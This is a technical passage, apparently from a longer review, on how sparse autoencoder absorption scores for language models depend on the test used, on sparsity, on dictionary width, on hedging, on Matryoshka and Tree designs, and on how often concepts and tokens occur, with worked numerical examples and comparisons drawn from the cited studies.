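The estimate assumes that unrelated latents don't tend to point towards or away from the probe direction, that a latent's firing strength is independent of its cosine with the probe, and that a word in the test prompt activates about as many latents as an average token. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, a few strong latents could be well aligned with the probe and fire on almost every word, which would make the background much larger.

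One way to check is to replace the probe direction with a random direction and repeat the calculation on the same words. This random-direction null uses the SAE's measured firing strengths and number of active latents instead of assuming them. Repeating it with many random directions shows how much the background varies. The variation will be large if a few latents fire much more strongly than the rest, or if many active latents point in similar directions.

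However, a trained probe may overlap with unrelated latents more than a random direction does, because the probe and the SAE both learned from the same kind of activations. The random-direction null can't detect this. In 2,304 dimensions, the positive part of a random direction's cosine similarity with any fixed vector averages 0.0083, regardless of how the SAE has arranged its decoder directions. Researchers can test for this extra overlap by training a probe on shuffled labels and using its direction as the null. They can also apply the real S probe to words that don't start with S and measure how much positive projection the latents outside the main set contribute.

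### When the two tests disagree

Both tests were developed on first letters, so they may not agree on other concepts. In an August 2026 post, Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) tried them on properties such as capitalisation, words in all capitals and common suffixes. Only capitalisation had enough candidate tokens for a useful comparison; the others had between 9 and 33.

For "is capitalised", the projection test flagged about 16 of 130 tokens (12%, with a 95% range of 7.7% to 19.1%). With a random direction in place of the probe, it flagged 3% (1.4% to 8.1%). As already described, the ablation test flagged none of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or the 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

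For these projection figures, kubadvorak counted the tokens on which a single latent outside the main set dominates the others, using a "dominance ratio" of 3. The post doesn't define the ratio further, but it probably means that the largest contribution must be at least three times the next largest. The figures are not *SAEBench* scores, because the *SAEBench* formula adds up all positive contributions and doesn't require one latent to dominate.

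For example, suppose the main latents contribute 6 and three others contribute 3 in total. If the three contribute 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the largest contribution is eight times the next, so the dominance test flags the token. If they contribute 1 each, it doesn't. The *SAEBench* score is 0.33 in both cases. The dominance test therefore excludes most of the diffuse background from unrelated latents, so we can't use kubadvorak's result to estimate how much the *SAEBench* score overstates absorption of capitalisation, or the 3% figure to correct it.

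kubadvorak's own reading is that the projection test over-reports. If the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, as in feature hedging, one of them will sometimes have a much larger projection than the rest by chance or because of the geometry of the SAE, without being a substitute that the model relies on. The small size of the effect fits this reading. On spelling, the same projection test flagged 53% of tokens, more than four times as many.

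Alternatively, the ablation test may miss information that is in the latents, either because several latents share the concept or because the model answers the prompt in another way, for instance by using stored information about the token's spelling. The capitalisation direction could still be present in the latents and matter for other tasks. If so, "over-reports" is the wrong word, because using it assumes the ablation result is correct.

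The ablation test's lower sensitivity might explain part of the disagreement. For Gemma 2 9B, the ablation test gave a rate of 4.5% on spelling. The projection test gave 53% on spelling and 12% on capitalisation. If the ablation rate were lower on capitalisation by the same factor, it would be about 1%, or three of the 273 tokens, and a result of zero would occur about 6% of the time. The zero for Gemma 2 2B is harder to explain this way. Its spelling rate of 3.2% would become about 0.7%, or five of 727 tokens, and zero would occur less than 1% of the time. These estimates are rough because the two tests may not take their percentages of the same set of tokens.

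The evidence is thin in other ways too. The excess over the random direction is about 12 tokens, which kubadvorak calls marginal. The result comes from one concept, one family of models and one type of SAE. The post also gives no example in which relying on the projection test would have led to a wrong conclusion.

Researchers could decide between the two readings by intervening on the 16 or so flagged tokens in stages. They could first remove the whole activation's component along the capitalisation direction. If the model still answered correctly, it wouldn't be using that direction for this task, and the ablation test couldn't show whether the SAE had absorbed the concept. If the answer changed, they could remove only the dominant latent's contribution to that component, and then the combined contribution of all latents outside the main set. A large effect from the dominant latent would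 point to absorption that the standard ablation test had missed. A large effect only from the whole group would mean that the latents share the concept.

Which test matters more also depends on what the SAE is for. Someone who wants to explain how the model produces an answer needs the ablation test, because the explanation should include only directions the model uses. Someone who uses a latent to detect a concept, such as deception, needs to know whether it fires whenever the concept is present. For detection, a main latent that doesn't fire is a failure even if the model ignores the concept on that prompt, and the full absorption rate is more informative than the graded score.

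## How sparsity and dictionary size change the scores

An SAE's L0 and width affect its absorption score in two ways. They change what the SAE learns, so a sparser or wider SAE may really absorb more. They also change what the test can detect. For example, a main latent that fires on nearly every word is almost never silent, so the ablation test finds little absorption however badly the latent represents the concept. Researchers need to separate these effects before they can say one SAE is better than another.

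### The measured trends

In Gemma Scope, the main first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Chanin and colleagues found that mean F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. They warn against treating these peaks as the best L0, because the peak differs from letter to letter. The best L0 also depends on how the latents are used, and 75 to 150 worked best when they edited latents to make the model name a different letter.

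The ablation absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as width grew, but showed no obvious pattern by layer. kubadvorak found the same trend with L0 in the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve had the same shape as the *SAEBench* curve for JumpReLU SAEs, but the rates were about a third as high. kubadvorak attributes the gap to Google's better training. Different tests may also explain part of the gap, since kubadvorak's rates appear to come from the ablation test and *SAEBench* uses projections.

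Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with width for every kind, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design. It also got worse with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

What the SAEs learn may explain both trends. In the toy models, absorption also increased with a stronger sparsity penalty. A wider SAE has room for more latents specific to single words, such as "short". A narrow SAE may lack a latent for "short" that could absorb the S direction.

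### Comparing SAEs at different L0

Absorption depends strongly on L0, so a new design can seem better just because its SAEs are less sparse. kubadvorak's two endpoints allow a rough estimate of this error. If the absorption rate followed a power law between them, doubling L0 would cut the rate by about 44%. An SAE with a target L0 of 40 but an actual L0 of 80 would then show a large improvement unrelated to its design.

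Researchers can set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in most other designs they can only adjust a penalty and see what L0 results. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for the same six L0 values, from 20 to 640, with every design but didn't always hit them. Their chart of how width affects scores averages all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, and the designs are distributed unevenly over that range. They therefore advise using the chart to see trends with width, not to compare designs.

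### Training wide SAEs on the same data

All of these SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, that makes 20 billion latent activations, so each latent fires about 4.9 million times on average in an SAE with 4,096 latents, compared with about 305,000 times in one with 65,536. The widest SAEs may therefore be less fully trained.

Undertraining could bias the absorption score in either direction. An undertrained "short" latent may not yet have absorbed much of the S direction, which would make wide SAEs look better than they would after longer training. But an undertrained "starts with S" latent may miss words for reasons other than absorption, and some of those misses could be counted as absorption.

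Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training. Many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. Longer training would therefore probably change the scores little at this middle width, but the researchers suggest that larger dictionaries may benefit from it. Training one wide SAE for several times as long would show how much of the width trend remains.

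### Splitting that hides absorption

Width and sparsity also affect which latents count as main latents. Chanin and colleagues found more feature splitting at low L0, and each additional main latent may detect words that the others miss. The absorption score can therefore fall even if the original latent misses just as many words as before.

Suppose the probe detects 950 S words. The first main latent fires on 800 of them and on no other words, and more specific latents absorb the remaining 150. One of these fires on 60 words that begin with "st". Adding it to the k-sparse probe raises F1 from 0.914 to 0.950. This gain is above the 0.03 threshold, so the latent is added to the main set, and the absorption rate falls from 15.8% (150/950) to 9.5% (90/950). If the "st" latent had covered only 45 words, F1 would have risen by 0.027, the latent would not have been added, and the rate would have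 stayed at 15.8%.

A researcher could reasonably call the "st" latent a split or an absorber. Either way, the absorption rates of two SAEs aren't comparable if one has a single main latent per letter and the other has three. Publishing the rate for the first main latent alone, next to the usual rate, would show how much the result depends on this choice.

### Latents that fire on nearly everything

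At high L0, a main latent can have a low absorption rate just because it fires on most words. Suppose 10% of test words start with S and the main latent fires on 95% of all words, whatever their first letter. Its recall is 0.95, so the ablation absorption rate can't exceed 5%. But its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18, so it is useless as an S detector.

An extreme case is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations with a fixed set of directions and no sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues include it as a baseline, treating each component as a latent. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions, 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. Since a component is almost never exactly zero, the ablation test would find almost no absorption, even though PCA isn't designed to find separate concepts.

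The projection test is less vulnerable to this problem, because it measures how much the main latents contribute as well as whether they fire. Under the settings in the *SAEBench* paper, high L0 biases the test in the other direction, because the background from unrelated latents grows as more of them are active. By the earlier estimate, this background is about 0.2 times an average activation at an L0 of 22 and 3.7 times at an L0 of 445. Karvonen and colleagues still found less absorption at higher L0, so the background can't explain that trend.

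### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

*Feature Hedging* shows why a narrow SAE often isn't the solution, even if absorption increases with width. When an SAE has too few latents to give two correlated concepts one each, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second concept into the latent for the first.

The smallest case has two concepts and one latent. As in the earlier absorption example, let the parent $f_1$ appear alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child $f_2$ on 5%. Suppose the SAE's only latent uses the direction $f_1 + c f_2$, scaled to length one, for both its encoder and its decoder. Ignoring offsets and the sparsity penalty, its expected squared error is

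$$E(c) = 0.30 - \frac{0.20 + 0.05\,(1+c)^2}{1+c^2}.$$

The 0.30 is the average squared length of the inputs, and the fraction is the part that the latent reconstructs. A clean parent latent has $c = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $c \approx 0.24$. Training on reconstruction alone therefore favours a latent that is about a quarter child.

The paper's experiment with these probabilities gave almost the same result. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. A higher L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never appears without the parent, so mixing the two doesn't make the latent fire more often.

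Hedging can also occur between concepts that have no hierarchy. When two such concepts were positively correlated, a single latent mixed them at a low L1 penalty but learned only the first concept at a high one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second concept, and raising the penalty didn't change this. Adding a second latent to the SAE eliminated hedging in both cases. For a parent and child concept, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

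Both absorption tests would give the hedged parent latent a perfect score. It fires at 0.97 when the parent appears alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present, so it always fires when it should, and no other latent could represent the concept in its place. But the latent no longer represents only the parent. If the child could appear without the parent, the latent would fire on it at 0.23.

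The tests can't detect such false positives because they score only words that have the concept. If a narrow SAE's "starts with S" latent also contained part of a correlated concept, it might fire on words that have the correlated concept but start with other letters. This would lower precision without changing the absorption score.

### Measuring hedging in language models

*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. The paper also continues training a copy on the same tokens without adding latents. An old latent that had been hedging should lose some of a concept once that concept gets its own latent. The paper therefore compares the old latents' decoder directions in the two SAEs and measures how much of the difference lies along the new latents' directions. It then subtracts the amount that lies along 64 random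 directions and calls the average result the hedging degree.

They looked at the decoder because absorption can leave the parent's decoder direction unchanged, so a change there points to hedging.

The researchers tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it remained above zero at the largest width. Very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but the effect was small compared with that of width. In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets took part of its direction from an older latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages often use to link to style sheets.

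In *SAEBench*, the SAEs with about 4,000 latents have the best absorption scores within most designs, but hedging is also severe in this size range. Their scores may be better partly because hedging, which the test doesn't measure, has replaced some of the absorption.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Hedging can also occur when an SAE has enough latents but can't use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* using artificial activations, where they knew the average number of concepts present, which they call the true L0.

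In the first experiment, each of five concepts was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts. The researchers then took a perfect SAE and trained it further at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. Since the SAE was correct at the start, the further training must have caused these errors.

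They then scaled up to 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed in other concepts, and those for common concepts were hit hardest |
| 11 | The correct concepts |
| 18 | Many correct latents, but also some mixtures |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct SAE would look much worse on such a plot.

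Starting training with too low an L0 may cause lasting errors in an SAE's latents. When L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11, the SAE still learned the correct concepts, but when it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents remained wrong.

A low L0 can therefore raise an absorption score in two ways, by encouraging real absorption and by leaving small amounts of common concepts in many other latents. Suppose the limit on active latents keeps the "starts with S" latent off for some word, and a latent for a correlated concept contains a little of the S direction. Under the settings in the *SAEBench* paper, that word gets a projection absorption score of 1. This score results from a general mixing of correlated concepts, and there may be no specific latent like "short" that has replaced the "starts with S" latent for that word.

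We can't find the right L0 from an absorption score either. In kubadvorak's results, absorption was lowest at an L0 of 445, and we couldn't tell from the score if that was far too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose another check, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If latents mix the same concepts, their directions should overlap more. In the 50-concept experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true L0, sparse probing results were best at the L0 where the average was lowest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

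### Matryoshka SAEs

The clearest improvement in absorption scores comes from Matryoshka SAEs. The largest one in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* has 65,536 latents. During training, it reconstructs the activation separately from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and from the full set. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors. Early latents are used in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general concepts, while later ones can specialise.

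This penalizes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is among the last. If the S latent doesn't fire on `_short`, only the full SAE can still recover the S direction, because the four smaller ones don't include the "short" latent.

We can calculate the cost by treating an inner level as the single-latent SAE above, with the same probabilities. The child's latent isn't available at this level, so the parent's latent has three options:

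| Parent's latent at the inner level | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Fires on every instance of the parent and represents only the parent | 0.050 |
| Doesn't fire when the child is present (full absorption) | 0.100 |
| Mixes in about a quarter of the child (hedging) | 0.038 |

The nested loss discourages absorption, which doubles the inner error, but encourages hedging, which lowers it. *Feature Hedging* makes this argument in general terms, describing the inner levels as very narrow SAEs and the design as trading absorption for hedging.

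The Matryoshka team found much less absorption in their SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Both types had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

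The mismatches described above don't explain this gap, because L0, width and training data were all the same. Splitting should even have helped the BatchTopK SAE, since any of its three main latents per letter could fire on a word. The absolute figures depend on the version of the test, so 0.49 isn't comparable with the 0.127 from kubadvorak's replication.

Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others, which suggests that the gain isn't limited to spelling. Feeding their reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about as much as with BatchTopK at higher L0, despite their lower explained variance. On a chess model, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at high L0.

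The number of levels and the weights on their losses control the trade-off between absorption and the quality of the model's predictions. With three levels instead of five, the predictions degraded less but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption was slightly better, but the predictions degraded significantly more and the latents were harder to interpret. Putting more weight on the outer levels brought prediction quality close to BatchTopK's but increased absorption.

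*Feature Hedging* uses these weights to balance the two problems. Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder direction and hedging adds a positive one, so the right weight can make them cancel out. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, weighting the inner loss at 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest.

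The researchers then trained five-level Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost level had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs outperformed both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one concept-removal test, and they still scored well on absorption. On another concept-removal test, SAEs with higher inner weights did better, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The SAE with the lowest absorption score is therefore not necessarily the best one.

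### The Tree SAE comparison

The Tree SAE (Cao et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the network by assigning latents to parents and letting a child latent fire only when its parent fires. If the "short" latent is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire unless the S latent fires. However, each latent has only one parent, so if training assigned "short" to a latent for sizes, the "short" latent could still absorb the S direction.

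Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with 24,000 latents at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at four L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well on absorption, and both did better than TopK SAEs. These three designs used the same rule for choosing active latents, so they were matched on L0 as well as width. A fourth design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, did much worse than TopK, but the researchers fixed only its maximum number of active latents and let its average L0 vary. A difference in sparsity could therefore explain some of its poor result.

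The match on width is also inexact because some latents are dead, meaning they never or almost never fire. Cao and colleagues report many dead latents in Tree SAEs. An SAE with 24,000 latents, a quarter of them dead, effectively has 18,000. Since absorption tends to increase with width, dead latents could make a design look slightly better than it is.

The researchers also trained Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with 6,000 and 49,000 latents. The Tree SAE had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE at the smallest size and about the same at the largest. The comparison between the two designs is fair at each size, but it doesn't show the effect of width, because the researchers increased L0 in proportion to width. L0 was 32 at 24,000 latents, so it would be about 8 at the smallest size and 65 at the largest. Greater width should increase absorption and higher L0 should reduce it, so the two effects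 could cancel out.

GPT-2 small may also be too weak for this purpose, like Pythia-160M, which is similarly small. Repeating the comparison on Gemma 2 2B would better test whether the Tree SAE matches Matryoshka.

### Making a fair comparison

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained the same way. Researchers can then compare whole curves of absorption rate against L0, or compare the designs' absorption rates at a single L0. They should use the measured L0, not the target. Measuring L0 on the first-letter prompts is also worthwhile, because an SAE that averages 40 active latents on ordinary text may use more or fewer on those prompts.

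Researchers should compare SAEs with the same width and training data, and report how many latents are dead in each. To study the effect of width, they can hold L0 fixed and train the widest SAE for longer to check whether its score still changes.

Even then, absorption has to be interpreted alongside other scores. The four invented SAEs below have the same ablation absorption rate. Precision and recall are calculated for all the main latents together.

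| Absorption rate | Precision | Recall | Main latents per letter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1 | A good dedicated latent |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1 | The latent fires too widely, perhaps because of high L0 or hedging |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | Many misses that the test can't attribute to one other latent |
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 5 | The concept is split, and some of the main latents may be absorbers |

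Researchers should also train each SAE more than once, as *Feature Hedging* did with ten runs for each set of Matryoshka weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across runs or L0 values. Researchers therefore have to choose the main latents again for every SAE, and a difference between two designs means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

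## How frequency changes the scores

A latent can score well on a word list and badly on ordinary text without any change to the SAE, because the concept may be much more common in the list. Researchers need to keep three frequencies apart when they interpret a score:

| Frequency | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| How often the concept occurs | Share of tokens that start with S | Precision and F1, and whether the SAE learns a latent for the concept |
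| How often each token occurs | Occurrences of `_short` per million tokens | Whether the word has its own latent, and how much a miss on it matters in real text |
| How often the latent fires | Share of tokens on which latent 6510 is active | The highest precision and recall that the latent can reach |

### Rare concepts and precision

Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that have the concept, $r$ the latent's recall, and $f$ its false-positive rate, which is the share of tokens without the concept on which it fires. Then

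$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Take a latent with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 tokens:

| Tokens with the concept | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The latent fires at the same rate on each kind of token in every row. Recall and AUROC would not change, because neither depends on the ratio of positive to negative examples. The low precision still matters to anyone who uses the latent as a detector. If the concept were deception and occurred in 0.1% of cases, 11 out of 12 alarms would be false.

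Researchers can compare latents for concepts of different frequency by calculating the precision each would have if half of all examples were positive, which is $r/(r+f)$, or 0.99 here. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also corrects for frequency, in a score for whether a latent fires within a single concept. The score doesn't penalise a latent for covering only part of the concept. Even after this correction, the most dominant quarter of latents scored as less pure than the rest across 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data.

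Both absorption metrics score only words that have the concept, so their formulas don't include the base rate. The base rate can still affect the scores, because the choice of main latents depends on F1. Suppose a second latent would raise recall from 0.80 to 0.90 and add no false positives. If 10% of test words have the concept, F1 rises by 0.058 and the second latent becomes a main latent. If only 0.1% have it, F1 rises by 0.016, below the threshold of 0.03, so the second latent is left out and the words that only it covers count as misses.

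### Counting words or counting text

First-letter tests take their words from the model's vocabulary and use each one once, so a token that the model almost never sees counts as much as `_so` or `_said`. The result can be very different from the share of S words that the main latent would miss in a real document.

Suppose the reference probe detects 1,000 S words, and the SAE absorbs 60 of them:

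| Words | Number | Occurrences of each per million tokens | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 800 | 20 |
| Less common | 350 | 40 | 35 |
| Rare | 600 | 2 | 5 |

The vocabulary-weighted absorption rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. In a million tokens of text, S words occur 55,200 times, and absorbed words account for 17,410 of those occurrences, so the text-weighted rate is 31.5%. If the SAE had instead absorbed 55 rare words and five less common ones, the vocabulary-weighted rate would still be 6%, but the text-weighted rate would be below 0.6%.

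The text-weighted rate may be higher, because absorbing a parent into a child improves sparsity more when the child is common. Both standard metrics weight by vocabulary, so the published rates don't show whether it is. The vocabulary-weighted rate is useful for studying how an SAE's dictionary is organised, but anyone who plans to monitor text with a latent needs the text-weighted rate.

Multiplying published results by word frequencies won't always work. Chanin and colleagues sample at most 200 of a letter's silent cases, so if there are 800, each word has a one in four chance of being tested. In the example above, a single common word accounts for about 1.4% of all S occurrences. Scaled up by four, it would add almost six percentage points to the estimate if sampled and nothing if not. Testing every common word and sampling only the rare ones would avoid this. The latent may also behave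 differently on a word in the spelling prompt than on the same word in a news article, so sampling real text is better than reweighting.

### Common concepts get latents first

Frequency also affects whether there is a dedicated latent to test. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain this with a simple model in which each concept is either present at strength 1 or absent. Without a latent for concept $i$, the SAE incurs an error of 1 each time the concept occurs. With one, it incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. If the concept occurs with probability $p_i$, the latent reduces the average loss by

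$$p_i(1-\lambda).$$

An SAE with $N$ latents therefore achieves the lowest loss by using them for the $N$ most common concepts. Representing a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens reduces the loss 100 times as much as representing one that occurs on 0.01%. Michaud and colleagues point out that this agrees with a 2024 analysis of SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which found that the SAEs learn latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

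An SAE can fail to learn concepts in order of frequency if a common concept varies continuously. For example, if a concept's activations lie on a circle, an SAE can keep lowering its loss slightly by adding latents that each cover a smaller arc. In a simulation where the most common concept varied this way and all others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only three million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. When they also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. Their model also assumes that each latent represents only one concept, which rules out absorption.

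In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts. They placed 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common concept could occur on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000, with an average of about 20 concepts per input. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so width and sparsity matched the data. They scored recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest decoder direction.

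The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were common. The Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

The distribution of frequencies helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct its input so well while representing so few concepts. The distribution is log-uniform, so each tenfold range of frequency contains the same number of concepts. The most common 9% of concepts therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE that learned only those concepts would have the directions that make up most of the signal.

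Uneven frequencies explain only part of the poor recovery. When Korznikov and colleagues made all concepts equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so uneven frequencies caused its drop to 43%. The other three designs recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies (BatchTopK matched three concepts out of 3,200), so something else was already preventing them from finding the right directions. TopK's advantage may not extend to language models. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, versions of TopK with partly random weights scored nearly as well as the trained one, and the researchers concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data.

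The concepts in this experiment occurred independently, with no parent-child hierarchy to cause absorption. A concept can therefore lack a latent simply because it is rare. The absorption metrics don't describe this case well, because they use the best available latent as if it were dedicated to the concept.

### Tokens with and without their own latent

Token identity is a convenient concept for studying frequency because its labels are certain and its frequency is easy to count. It also matters for absorption, since the latents that absorb first letters mostly track single words.

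Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They found that the most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Small SAEs had too few latents for any to be specific to a few tokens, medium ones had latents that covered several tokens, and the largest ones tended to have latents that responded to particular tokens. This supports the explanation that wide SAEs absorb more because they have more latents for single words.

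Their proposed solution is to store one vector for each token in a lookup table and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

where $t$ is the current token. The latents no longer have to spell out which token it is. In GPT-2 small, these SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents.

The table would complicate an absorption test. Its entry for `_short` could contain the S direction, and the "starts with S" latent could then fail to fire on that token without any other latent taking its place. The ablation test would detect no absorption despite this failure. To make the scores comparable, researchers would have to treat each table entry as a latent that fires on one token.

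In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents in six models for those that respond to one word and its variants. Their main criteria use the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. At least 60% of these must be forms of the same word, the strongest activation must clearly exceed the next, and the word must be complete. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents met the criteria, 331 of them in the first layer (layer 0).

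| Frequency rank of the token | Share of single-token latents in layer 0 | Share of other latents | Single-token latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 24 |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 2 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that single-token latents are concentrated on words of middling frequency rather than very common or very rare ones. The last column, calculated from the 331 latents and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, suggests instead that a token in the top 1,000 is almost as likely to have a latent as one of middling frequency, and that both are about ten times as likely to have one as a rare token. These estimates are rough because the complete-word rule excludes different shares of the three groups, but they fit Dooms and Wilhelm's account better than the raw percentages do.

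A very common token can also have several latents, each for a different context. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two others cover apostrophes in phrases such as "I'll" and in words such as "don't". Any one of these latents would have poor recall on apostrophes as a whole, although the three together might cover them well.

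### How far the counts depend on the detector

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, presented at ICLR 2026, reported that single-token latents are concentrated in layer 0 and that they are about 46 times as common there in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Cho and colleagues' longer analysis weakens both findings.

They attribute the near-absence of these latents in Llama Scope to the detector. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained as TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, which changed the activation distribution that the detector's criteria rely on. A different detector, which compares each decoder direction with the model's token embeddings, found 2,872 single-token latents in the same collection. Each fired on its expected token at least once in a sample of text.

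Single-token latents are clearly concentrated in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, which has 91% of them. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 has only 3%, but the two figures come from different detectors. Gemma's detector accepts a latent only if its best match with a token stands out more than in 99% of the latents in the same layer, so it can accept at most about 1% of any layer, or 164 of 16,384 latents. Even if Gemma's layer 0 were full of single-token latents, it could have at most about 6% of the 2,626 found across the model.

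The same cap affects a comparison of ten SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In most of them, between 0.92% and 1.00% of latents were single-token. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the activation function makes little difference, but the cap would hide any differences above 1%. One fixed threshold for all layers and SAEs would give a fairer count.

### Lost information or a shared code

If `_sphinx` has no latent of its own, the SAE may have lost the word's identity or may represent it with a combination of latents. Combinations can distinguish many words. With three of 20 latents active at a time, there are 1,140 possible sets, even ignoring how strongly each latent fires.

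The higher reconstruction error on rare tokens suggests that some information is lost, but it doesn't show whether that information is what distinguishes one word from another. Researchers can test this by training a probe to separate `_sphinx` from similar words and applying it to the reconstruction.

Training does little to reduce errors on rare tokens, because they add little to the average loss. A squared error of 100 on a token that occurs twice per million adds 0.0002 to that average. A squared error of 1 on a token that occurs 1,000 times per million adds 0.001, which is five times as much.

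Cho and colleagues provide some evidence about sharing from ablations. They removed single-token latents one at a time and measured how far the token fell in a ranking of the whole vocabulary, calculated directly from the changed activation. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents in Llama Scope. In Gemma Scope, it did so for 62% to 71% of latents for the two Gemma 2 models and 91% for Gemma 3 1B. They interpret a high percentage as a sign of redundancy, in which other latents make up for the missing one.

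However, they subtracted the latent's contribution from the model's original activation, which leaves in the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. The remaining signal could therefore come from that error. Repeating the measurement on the reconstruction alone would show how much signal the other latents carry.

Sharing latents would also bias the ablation absorption rate, because the test requires one dominant latent. If the main latent did not activate on either a common word with its own latent or a rare word that depends on several, the test would count absorption only for the common word.

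### Why the best L0 differs between letters

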